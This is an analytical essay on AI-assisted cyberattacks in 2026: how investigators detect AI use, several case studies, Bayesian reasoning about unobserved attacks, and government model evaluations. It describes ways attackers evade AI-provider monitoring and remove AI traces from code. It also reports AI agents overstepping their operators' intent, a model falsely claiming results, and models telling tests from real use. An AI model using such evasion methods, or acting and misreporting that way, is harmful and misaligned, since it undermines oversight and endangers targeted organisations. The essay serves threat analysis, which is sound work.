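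Mosk's estimate for the Glasswing products is consistent with a moderate wave of attacks but not a very large one. In the earlier worked example of a state using up its old stock, attacks rose to two and a half times their previous level, well outside the margin of error, but a rise of a third would be easy to miss. The comparison could also miss a rise in attacks across all products, since holders of exploits for Oracle or Fortinet products also had reason to use them quickly. VulnCheck's totals avoid this problem, but they cover a half-year that began three months before the launch.

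By contrast, the security company Rapid7 (2026) reported that newly exploited vulnerabilities had jumped by as much as 40% in the second quarter of 2026. But the increase need not consist of zero-days, and it fits Google's account of faster attacks on disclosed flaws equally well. The growth also started before Mythos Preview. The number of new high and critical flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025, according to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report*.

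There was probably no large wave of detected zero-day attacks in the first half of 2026. Of the several possible reasons, only some imply that states or criminals with offensive AI capability chose to wait.

Holders of exploits may have seen little danger of losing them. As noted in the forum post itself, Mythos Preview may find different flaws from the ones used in the best human-built exploits. And by November 2026, outside maintainers had fixed only 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Lbath and colleagues count in Anthropic's bulk reports. A holder could reasonably expect an exploit for neglected open-source code to last, but not one for Chrome.

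Others may have accepted the danger, which is the best choice in the timing models for a state saving an exploit for a major war. According to the post, actors who expect to get similar AI soon may care less about their current stock of exploits, which would give them little reason to rush or to hold back.

The hurry may have begun before Anthropic's announcement, since AI had been getting better at finding flaws for months and a well-informed agency could have noticed on its own. Rapid7's doubling in 2025 and the rise in VulnCheck's share of flaws exploited by publication day, from 23.6% in 2024 to 28.96%, both fit this idea. Google's count of 90 zero-days fits it less well, because it was still below the total for 2023, when AI could do much less.

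Holders of exploits that would soon be patched could also have rushed to use them without causing a visible wave of attacks. They could have used an exploit once, quietly, to gain the kind of lasting foothold that analysts attribute to Volt Typhoon. The vendor's patch would then fix the flaw but not remove the intruder.

Some attackers with secret exploits might have waited until the patch came out and then attacked everyone who had not installed it. In the catalogues, an old secret exploit used three days after disclosure looks the same as one built from the patch in three days. Part of the rise in n-day attacks that Google reports could therefore come from exploits that attackers already had, though the published figures don't indicate how much.

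Investigators may later be able to distinguish between these explanations by dating each exploit's code and first use. Finding many break-ins from spring 2026 that used exploits built years earlier would support the idea of a quiet rush. If the exploits were new, the better explanation would be that attackers had become faster at making them.

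## How investigators recognise AI in an attack

Investigators rely mainly on two kinds of evidence to recognise AI in an attack, because catalogues of exploited flaws do not record AI's role. Companies that host AI models can read what their customers asked for. Everyone else has to look for signs of AI in the attacker's code or behaviour on the victim's network. Attackers also occasionally leave their own files where others can read them, which is how some of the best-documented cases of 2026 came to light.

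### What a model company can see

Account records are the most direct evidence because they contain the requests themselves. They can also reveal preparation for an attack that has not happened yet. Anthropic gave Verizon, which publishes a yearly study of data breaches, figures on 793 threat actors who broke its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median actor sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and the most active with 40 to 50. Verizon still concluded that attackers were mostly using AI to automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew.

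An AI company usually can't see what happens after a conversation ends. If a customer gets help with an exploit and doesn't return, the company may never learn whether the exploit worked or who the target was. It may also struggle to tell a criminal from a professional security tester, since both ask similar questions.

Attackers can make AI companies' records harder to interpret. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a Chinese-linked group that used relay software to pool many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Each company then sees only fragments of the work. An attacker might use one account to ask how a router handles logins and another to get help with a crashing script, and neither request looks alarming on its own. Another Chinese-linked group tried a script that registers premium accounts and cancels them immediately.

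An attacker that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no account records with an AI company. This is the largest gap in the evidence, and outsiders cannot measure it. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service sold as an independent model, relied on commercial models, so the gap is somewhat smaller than criminal advertising suggests. But an attacker can also divide the work, sending harmless-looking questions to a commercial model and incriminating ones to a private model. The company running the commercial model would then have records of the attacker but still badly underestimate what the attacker could do.

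### Anthropic's 2025 espionage report

The best-known case based on account records is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Mengesha and colleagues call the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack that needed little human intervention. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions, such as whether to go from scouting a network to breaking in.

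Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic for not publishing indicators of compromise, which are details such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can search for in their logs. Without them, outsiders could not confirm who was behind the campaign or how much the AI had done. Critics pointed out that the attackers mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools, which people had been automating for years. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in its model looking powerful.

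The criticism weakens the claim about China more than the claim about automation. Anthropic could read the group's requests and Claude's answers, and it had little reason to invent the embarrassing mistakes it reported. The 80–90% figure is still easy to misread, because it measures the AI's share of the work, not how difficult it was. An agent can do most of the work in an attack by running a thousand routine scans, even if a competent person could have carried out the same attack more slowly.

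The group ran an espionage operation through the servers of Anthropic, an American company that could read every step. So the group was either careless about hiding its use of AI or thought it had little to lose if discovered. If it also had a private system for more sensitive targets, that system would not appear in Anthropic's records.

### The exploit Google found in May 2026

An investigator without account records has to work from the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group did this in the first case where it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Several well-known cybercriminals were planning to use the exploit together against many victims at once. Google found the exploit, told the maker of the affected software, and worked with the maker to disrupt the plan. Google thinks this may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

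The target was a popular open-source program for administering computer systems through a web browser. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. An attacker still needed a valid username and password, so the exploit was useful mainly to someone who had already stolen them.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and build the exploit. Its evidence came from the structure and contents of the script:

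- It contained many comments that explained the code as if to a student.
- One comment gave the flaw a severity score that the model had apparently made up.
- The layout was unusually tidy, with detailed help menus and a neat block of code for colouring text on the screen, as in the textbook examples that models learn from.

The invented severity score is probably the most telling clue. Public write-ups of known flaws usually include such a score, so a model trained on thousands of them may add one. A criminal writing a private attack script for an unreported flaw has no reason to include one.

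These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Google's case for AI discovery rests partly on the kind of flaw. The developer had built in an exception that trusted certain requests, which contradicted the program's own rule about checking everyone. Traditional automated tools look for crashes and mishandled input, and this flaw caused no crash. Language models are better than these tools at noticing that a program does something its author did not intend. But skilled people also notice such contradictions, so the type of flaw does not prove that a model found it.

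Outsiders can check little in this case either, because Google did not name the criminals, the software or the model. Google did not believe the model was its own, Gemini.

This is a rare case in which outsiders saw an unused exploit. Google found it while the criminals were apparently preparing a mass attack, much as Clop prepared to attack MOVEit, so the case is not evidence of restraint.

### Why the clues favour careless attackers

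An attacker can remove most of these clues in seconds by telling the model to leave out comments or by running the script through a program that deletes them. Compiling the code, which translates it into machine instructions, also removes the comments. The method therefore works best on attackers who use a model's output without editing it, and they are probably not the most skilled.

Attackers who use AI to disguise malware can still leave signs of AI in the code. Google found that CANFAIL, malware that Russian-linked intruders used against Ukrainian organisations, contained harmless padding to disguise its purpose. The model had added comments identifying the padding as unused. A related program, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times for no apparent reason. Deleting CANFAIL's comments and varying LONGSTREAM's padding would have made the attackers much harder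 to catch.

Malware that contacts a model while it runs gives firmer evidence of AI use. PROMPTSPY, a program for spying on Android phones, sends a description of the screen to a Gemini model, which replies with the taps and swipes to make. Investigators found the prompt and the model's name inside the program, so they did not have to judge its style. But most uses of AI end before the attack begins. If an attacker builds an exploit with a model's help in March and uses the exploit in June, investigators will find no connection to the model during the attack.

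Clues in code can also make attackers look more capable than they are. After software makers patched two flaws in the web programming language PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them. Anyone who counted scripts in an AI style would have greatly overestimated the growth in offensive capability.

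Behaviour on a victim's network is harder to disguise than code comments. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use ARTEX and similar systems of AI agents. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary scripts are fast too. A stronger sign is an intruder that fails, works out why and tries something sensible within seconds, hour after hour. An attacker can avoid suspicion by slowing its agents down, but it then loses some of their advantage. A spy with one valuable target can accept that loss more easily than a criminal with thousands.

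### The strongest cases since May

The best evidence of an AI system finding a zero-day during a real attack comes from Amazon's security team. On 10 September 2026, the team found a control panel for Cairn, a free system of AI agents for testing network security. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the operator had left the panel on the internet without a password, so Amazon could read the prompts, the settings and the history of what the agents had done.

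The operator picked the targets, universities in East Asia, and told the agents to get control of a server, leaving them to choose the methods. On one server they found MONAI Label, a program that researchers use to label medical scans. It saved uploaded files under whatever name the sender supplied, without checking that the file stayed in the right folder. After about 11 minutes, the agents could write files to the server. In a later session they planted a file that Python runs whenever it starts, then triggered a function that started Python, which gave them full control.

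Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, describes some of the agents' failures. In one attempt, they took 148 actions over 16 hours without success. In another, they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations.

MONAI Label was also an easy target because it required no login by default and its latest release was from 2024. The case shows that freely available agents can find and use an unknown flaw in neglected software, which is much easier than breaking into a modern phone. Amazon linked the operator to China with moderate confidence, based on the Chinese prompts, time zone and choice of targets, but did not connect the attack to any government.

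Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that the flaw is now on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. If the control panel had been password-protected, the flaw might have appeared on the list as an ordinary zero-day, or not at all. The agents found the flaw when they needed it and used it soon afterwards, so the attackers never had a stockpiled exploit to hold back.

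In November Google reported what it believed was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that Google calls "exploit_agent". According to Otto, it monitors widely used software for patches, compares the old and new code to work out what the developer fixed, then writes and launches an exploit. It attacks known flaws that people have not patched yet, so it is evidence that AI can exploit flaws quickly, not that it can discover zero-days. Stolen data on one of the hackers' servers appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites.

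The system used both commercial models and models on the hackers' own computers, so no single AI company would have seen all of it. Google identified the operators as Russian speakers from comments in the code, including instructions on where to enter the access keys for "auto-exploitation". It also found that such tools favour speed over stealth and leave obvious traces. Attackers may not mind leaving traces if they can quickly replace a lost exploit.

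Investigators also relied on files to recognise AI in another Google case. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who used an AI coding assistant and prewritten instructions for agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The agents ran on the cloud computers of an organisation the criminal had hacked, which may be how investigators saw the instructions.

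Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a July report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on a Chinese-speaking hacker who directed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through Telegram messages. The AI surveyed possible targets and their flaws on its own. But according to OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, the hacker manually carried out the break-ins that had confirmed results. A database that recorded only whether AI was used would put this case in the same category as exploit_agent.

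Cisco Talos has collected many more of these accidental records from machines that attackers had used. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor keep a log of prompts on the user's computer. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that these logs showed people writing malware, expanding criminal campaigns and looking for vulnerabilities. Beginners produced limited tools that they could not improve, while experts got models to build very sophisticated ones. If skill matters that much, the careless users investigators catch most easily are a poor guide to what the best attackers can do with the same model.

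### State groups preparing to attack

Google's May report also covers Chinese and North Korean groups that used AI to study vulnerabilities before any attack Google could identify. One group, UNC2814, asked Gemini to help it examine TP-Link router firmware and programs that companies use to exchange files. It was looking for one of the most valuable kinds of flaw, which lets an attacker run code on a device without logging in.

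Other hackers experimented with an add-on for Claude built from more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, which WooYun, a Chinese platform for reporting flaws, had collected between 2010 and 2016. The add-on gives the model past cases to learn from, to help it find logic errors it might otherwise miss. Attackers can therefore use reports that helped defenders fix older software to search for flaws in newer software.

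The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks the group could not practically have managed so many exploits without AI. Attackers also tested AI agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable before using them.

This is some of the best public evidence that states are building offensive AI capability ahead of time, but much weaker evidence that they are holding back finished exploits. Google did not report that UNC2814 found a usable flaw, and APT45 was working on flaws that were already public. To identify restraint, an observer would need to know that a group had a working exploit and a suitable target and decided not to attack. Account records rarely show any of these things, though they do show that a group can prepare extensively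 without attacking.

It is also unclear why state hackers would do this on an American company's service. They may have wanted the best model available, or thought the work too routine to hide. If they thought it too routine, they probably do their most sensitive research where Google cannot see it.

### Why there is no reliable trend

Individual cases show that AI-run attacks happen, but it is much harder to estimate how common they are. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. It left open whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall, because cause and effect are difficult to establish. Mengesha and colleagues cite the review in arguing more broadly that people monitor AI harms mostly by counting news reports, without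 standard definitions or any adjustment for how widely AI is used. The count may therefore rise only because journalists have become more interested in the subject.

They tried to do better on one narrow question: of the financial firms with at least 1,000 employees that attackers target using AI, how many suffer a data breach each year? They compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025 but declined to estimate a trend.

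Verizon recorded 117 breaches at large financial firms in the first year and 50 in the second, while its count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. But it did not know the size of the firm in 648 of the first year's breaches and 892 of the second's. If 30% of those had been at large firms in both years, the large-firm total would have risen slightly, from about 311 to 318. The organisations that supply Verizon with data also change from year to year.

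No source recorded which breaches involved AI, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly every sophisticated attack on the sector now uses AI in some way. That is reasonable under their definition, which counts any use of AI, even help with wording an email. But if nearly every sophisticated attack counts as an AI attack, the number of AI attacks shows very little about how capable the attackers' AI is. Google's count of 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, twice the monthly average from earlier in the year, has a similar limitation, because nobody knows how many of them AI helped to find.

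Investigators also lack a count of failed attacks. Without it, a steady number of breaches could mean that nothing has changed, or that attempts have tripled and defences have improved. Attackers don't report their failures, and a large bank that repels an intruder usually handles it internally. Nearly all the incidents that Verizon recorded at large financial firms were successful breaches, which probably reflects what firms report rather than how often attackers succeed. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that government authorities may hold enough data for an estimate, since financial firms report breaches to them directly. But those reports would omit intrusions that firms never noticed, and a firm that notices one will rarely know which AI model the intruder used, if any.

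## What observed attacks reveal about AI capability

The public learns of an AI attack only if an attacker carries it out, a defender detects it and an investigator recognises that it used AI. If few or no such attacks are reported, attackers may lack an AI system that can find an unknown flaw in well-defended software and build a working exploit for it, or they may have one but one of these steps did not happen. To weigh these possibilities, an analyst must estimate how likely it is that so few attacks would be reported if attackers did have such a system.

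For one capable attacker in one year,

chance of observing an AI attack = use × detection × recognition

Use is the chance that the attacker uses its AI in an attack that year. Detection is the chance that somebody notices the attack, and recognition is the chance that investigators of a detected attack identify the AI.

### What a silent year is worth

Suppose a patient state attacks in only one year out of three, like the holder of the durable exploit in the earlier die example. If defenders detect 60% of such attacks and investigators recognise AI in 30% of those detected, the chance of observing an AI attack in a given year is 1/3 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.06. These inputs, like those in the examples that follow, are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

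Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the state has the capability, and then a year passes with no observed AI attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, compares how strongly each possibility predicted the silence. A capable state would stay out of the record 94% of the time. A state without the capability would always stay out of it, assuming no false alarms. The revised probability is

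(0.5 × 0.94) ÷ (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47 ÷ 0.97 = 48%

The year without an observed attack has barely changed the analyst's probability estimate. Ten such years in a row, if each is independent, would lower it to 35%.

By contrast, a careless criminal gang might attack every year. If defenders detect 90% of its attacks and investigators recognise AI in 80% of those, the chance of observing an AI attack in a given year is 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One year without an observed AI attack then lowers the probability that the gang has the capability from 50% to about 22%. For the patient state, the same drop would take about 21 such years.

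| Illustrative attacker | Use | Detection | Recognition | Chance of observing | After one silent year | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient state | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 48% | 35% |
| Same state, better recognition of AI | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 46% | 15% |
| Same state, perfect investigators | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 40% | 2% |
| Careless gang | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 22% | Under 0.001% |

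Even investigators who detect every attack learn little about a state's AI capability from one quiet year if the state attacks only one year in three, because most years have no attack to find.

The ten-year figures are probably too low, because silent years are not independent. A state that hides its AI well this year will probably hide it well next year. Suppose investigators are equally likely to recognise the state's AI 60% of the time or never, which still averages 30%. Ten silent years then lower the probability only to 39%, and no number of them can lower it below 33%.

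False alarms matter more when someone reports an attack. A security firm might attribute an exploit to AI because the code has tidy comments, when AI only tidied the code. If such mistakes happen in 2% of years, whether or not the state has the capability, one report raises the analyst's estimate that the state has it from 50% to about 80%, rather than 100%. A year with no reports still lowers the estimate from 50% to 48%.

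### When more attacks do not mean more capability

Observed attacks can also rise when no state has gained any capability. Suppose 100 states each have the capability and behave like the patient state, so the public sees about six AI attacks a year. Defenders then start searching the same software with AI, persistence falls, and each state now attacks in five years out of six. The public now sees 15 attacks a year. If investigators also become twice as good at recognising AI, the public sees 30, five times as many as at the start.

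Reported AI attacks can also fall as more states become capable of them. If the number of capable states doubled to 200 but they all moved to private models, so that investigators recognised AI in only 10% of detected attacks, the public would see four AI attacks a year instead of six.

How much the absence of observed attacks reveals also depends on timing. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their own vulnerability "by what one sees when the stakes are low or moderate", because the attacker may be waiting for a more important event. Suppose a state with offensive AI would use it in 5% of calm years but in every major crisis. With the same detection and recognition rates as before, a calm year with no recognized AI attack lowers the probability that the state has the capability from 50% to 49.8%, while a crisis with none lowers it to 45%. It would take about 22 such calm years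 to lower the probability as much as one such crisis.

### Can anything count against hidden capability?

A pessimist could use this reasoning to defend any estimate of the threat, by treating attacks as proof of capability and the absence of attacks as proof that attackers are hiding it. In the formula, the pessimist only has to lower the chances of use, detection and recognition until seeing no attacks doesn't change the initial estimate. This objection is serious because an agency or security company that wants a larger budget has an obvious reason to argue this way.

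Anyone who would become more confident that an attacker has AI capability after seeing an AI attack must become less confident after not seeing one. In the patient state's case, there is a 3% chance of seeing an attack, which would raise the probability that the state has the capability to 100%, and a 97% chance of seeing none, which would lower it to about 48%. Weighted by their chances, these two outcomes average to the starting probability of 50%. A pessimist may call silence weak evidence, but cannot consistently treat every reported attack as confirmation and silence as no evidence at all. Writing the three chances down before the year begins helps prevent anyone from adjusting them afterwards.

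Concealment should leave evidence even when attacks do not. Leaks are the clearest example, because they can expose capabilities that nobody has used. The Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools, and somebody leaked files from the Chinese contractor i-SOON. Suppose ten states each conceal a powerful AI system, and each has a 2% chance a year of a leak that reveals it. The chance of at least one leak is 64% over five years but only 13% over eight months. Claude Mythos Preview, the first publicly known model of this strength, is only about eight months old. The absence of a leak so far is therefore weak evidence against concealment, but it will become much stronger if it lasts until 2031.

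Investigators will probably also discover some intrusions long after they happen, as they did with Clop's tests of MOVEit. If disclosure delays were exponentially distributed with the 312-day average that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 56% of zero-day attacks would still be undisclosed after six months and 31% after a year. Someone counting today would miss many of the AI attacks from summer 2026 and should count again in 2028.

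Another sign would be overlap between the flaws that defenders fix and the exploits that attackers hold. Separate finders do seem to be discovering the same flaws. Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and somebody tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. That person may have been a fourth finder or may have heard about the reports. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. If states hold large stocks of AI-built exploits, defenders' AI should regularly find the flaws those exploits use, and old logs should sometimes show that a newly patched flaw was already in use. Mosk's study of Glasswing could not settle this, partly because an unused exploit leaves nothing in the logs.

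A state's purchases are less useful as evidence of its offensive capability than they used to be. A state that buys exploits has to pay brokers, who may disclose the sale, but an attacker can run an AI system for very little money. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long run with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 costs about $46. A ministry could spend that without anyone noticing. Thousands of runs on a privately trained model would require specialised chips and staff, but much civilian research requires them too, so acquiring them would not clearly indicate an offensive programme.

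Finally, we should expect states that are saving exploits for a crisis to use some of them when one comes. If a war over Taiwan began and investigators found no unusual intrusions after two years of going through the logs, it would be hard to defend the idea that China had a large reserve. Someone could still argue that China was saving its exploits for a bigger war, but each excuse of this kind makes the theory less plausible.

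None of these signs has yet clearly revealed a hidden arsenal of AI-built exploits, but officials can't wait until 2031 to plan their defences. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Someone who believes in hidden arsenals can reasonably ask for precautions now, provided they also say what evidence they expect to see by a given date and how far they would lower their estimate if it did not appear.

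### Could so many attackers all hold back?

The more attackers there are with a capability to hide, the less plausible it is that all of them are hiding it. A single patient state has a 94% chance of going a year without an observed attack. If 20 such states had the capability and acted independently, the chance of a year with no observed attack from any of them would be 29%. With 50 states it would be 5%, and with just three careless gangs it would be about 2%.

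Universal restraint would also be unstable. Once one holder attacks, the vendor may patch a flaw that others were saving, and everyone learns that such exploits are in circulation. In the timing models, both effects lower the persistence of unused exploits, which encourages the remaining holders to attack before theirs stop working. Dozens of governments and gangs would all have to resist this pressure without any agreement between them.

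But the chances of recognising AI in different states' attacks may not be independent, because the states use many of the same models and attack the same poorly monitored routers. Suppose again that investigators are equally likely to recognise AI 60% of the time or never, but that whichever is true now applies to all 50 states. The chance of a year with no recognised AI attack rises from 5% to about 50%. So it is hard to believe that 50 states have separately decided to wait, and much easier to believe that investigators are failing to recognise AI in all of their attacks for the same reason.

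Attackers have used freely available AI agents to find a zero-day in neglected medical software, and Google has reported an attack that AI ran from start to finish. But there is no public evidence of AI-built exploits against the best-defended targets. Few groups would have a use for such exploits, so restraint by a few disciplined states would be enough to explain why none have been seen.

### Tests that do not depend on attackers' choices

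Governments can also measure AI models' abilities without waiting for an attack. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), give models hacking tasks under controlled conditions.

One of AISI's measures is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or almost threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so well that the test could no longer measure them properly. The longest task in the test takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six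 of the tasks longer than eight hours every time. The direction of the trend is not in much doubt, but the details are uncertain because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break through step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in three of ten.

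At least one of those ranges, The Last Ones, was weaker evidence because its designers had deliberately left a way through. The designers of Zero Energy, a newer range described in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), did not. They worked out the likely threats and reviewed the network's security, as a careful company would, so a model had to find its own route. Both OpenAI models solved it. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, calls it the hardest range AISI has built. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation.

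The results for open-weight models are the most relevant to attackers, who can run these models unobserved. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, puts the gap in October at six to seven months. Lbath and colleagues estimate a gap of about eight months, based on twelve security benchmarks.

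The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company withheld the model's weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

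Not every open-weight model is this strong. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot (CAISI, 2026). In one test, models tried to use each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to run arbitrary code. The best models succeeded with an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 succeeded with none. Yet on The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A model can therefore do about half as well as its rivals on one test and fail another completely.

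A 50% prior that an attacker has access to AI capability makes no sense at the level of GLM-5.3, because any state or well-organised gang has been able to obtain the model since its release. If these attackers seem inactive, either they are not using it or nobody is noticing. The 50% prior fits only capability beyond the open-weight models, for which an attacker would need a private system, stolen weights or a way around a commercial model's safeguards.

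AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) and Lbath et al. describe several 2026 tests in which AI agents took actions their operators had not intended, including breaking into real organisations through previously unknown flaws.

### From a test score to an attack

A high score on The Last Ones does not mean that an attacker could get the same results against a real network. The test has no staff watching the network, no security software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also starts inside the network, whereas a real attacker first has to get in.

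Alarms matter most for weaker models. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the later Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. If an attacker could try ten times without penalty, these rates would give a 65% chance of at least one success with Kimi K3 and near certainty with Mythos Preview. If each failed attempt instead had a 50% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, the chances would fall to 18% and 75%.

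Another difference is that AISI and CAISI switch off safeguards when they test American closed models, because they want to measure the most a model can do. An ordinary customer would often get a refusal, and the company might close the account if it became suspicious. This difference matters much less for open-weight models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, and that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

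The attacker also has to supply whatever the model lacks. A gang needs to choose victims who will pay, and a spy needs to know which of 10,000 stolen files are worth reading. Cisco Talos found that experts got far more out of coding models than beginners did, which suggests that two groups with the same model can have very different capabilities.

Tests can also underestimate an attacker. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, and scores were still rising at the highest limit it tried. It also made no special effort to improve the performance of open-weight models, while a state could spend a year training one on its own collection of exploits. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up in a test.

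Test scores are better evidence of what AI can do than attack counts are, but they are less useful for predicting what a particular attacker will do with it. Several researchers have tried to combine both kinds of evidence.

### Risk models and attackers' intent

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each one estimates the expected damage in a year from four factors:

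number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As a hypothetical example, 100 gangs that each make five attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success would cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the total would rise to about $51 million. Moderate increases in each factor can therefore produce a large increase in risk. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor accounted for most of AI's effect.

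The researchers first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for a world with little or no AI. They then estimated how the factors would change as models scored better on two hacking benchmarks. For one of the nine kinds of attack, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale. They then used a computer to draw thousands of random combinations from these estimates and show the range of possible damage.

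In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and the experts' disagreements show why. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks and the damage varied far more than their estimates of the chance of success. Some of this is inevitable because a probability, unlike a number of attackers, cannot exceed 1. But the number of attackers and the number of attempts are also the two factors that depend on what attackers want, which benchmark scores don't measure.

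The language models generally predicted smaller increases in these quantities than the human experts did, and gave narrower ranges. There is no reason to think their forecasts drew on better information about attackers' plans, so the narrower ranges should not reassure anyone.

None of the four factors represents a decision to wait. If half of the 100 gangs were saving their exploits, the analyst would have to enter fewer attackers or fewer attempts, which would halve the estimated risk even though those gangs could attack at any time. The baseline has a related problem because it draws on threat reports and past cases, which cover only attacks that somebody noticed.

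A yearly average can also hide the danger of a crisis. Suppose 20 states each make one serious attempt a decade. The average is two attempts a year, whether they are spread evenly or all come in the first month of a war. Twenty at once might overwhelm responders who could cope with two a year, and each attack would then do more damage.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible method. It criticises the danger thresholds AI companies set for their models because many of these thresholds rest only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. OpenAI's highest threshold, for example, covers a model that can build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help. Such a threshold helps a company decide when to add safeguards, but it does not estimate who would attack or how often.

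Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which ones affect which others. Analysts can combine test results, incident reports and expert judgement in one network and update it as evidence arrives. The formula of use, detection and recognition is a very small network of this kind. An analyst could add the stakes, with arrows to every attacker's chance of use, so that a war would raise all those chances together. That would capture the clustering that a yearly average leaves out.

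Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the method on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Phishing is easier to assess than state sabotage because criminals send these messages constantly and lose little when a target recognises one, so the number of messages is a fair guide to what they can do. An analyst who applied the method to exploits saved for a war would have to rely on expert judgement to estimate how likely they were to be used, and would have very few past crises to check that estimate against.
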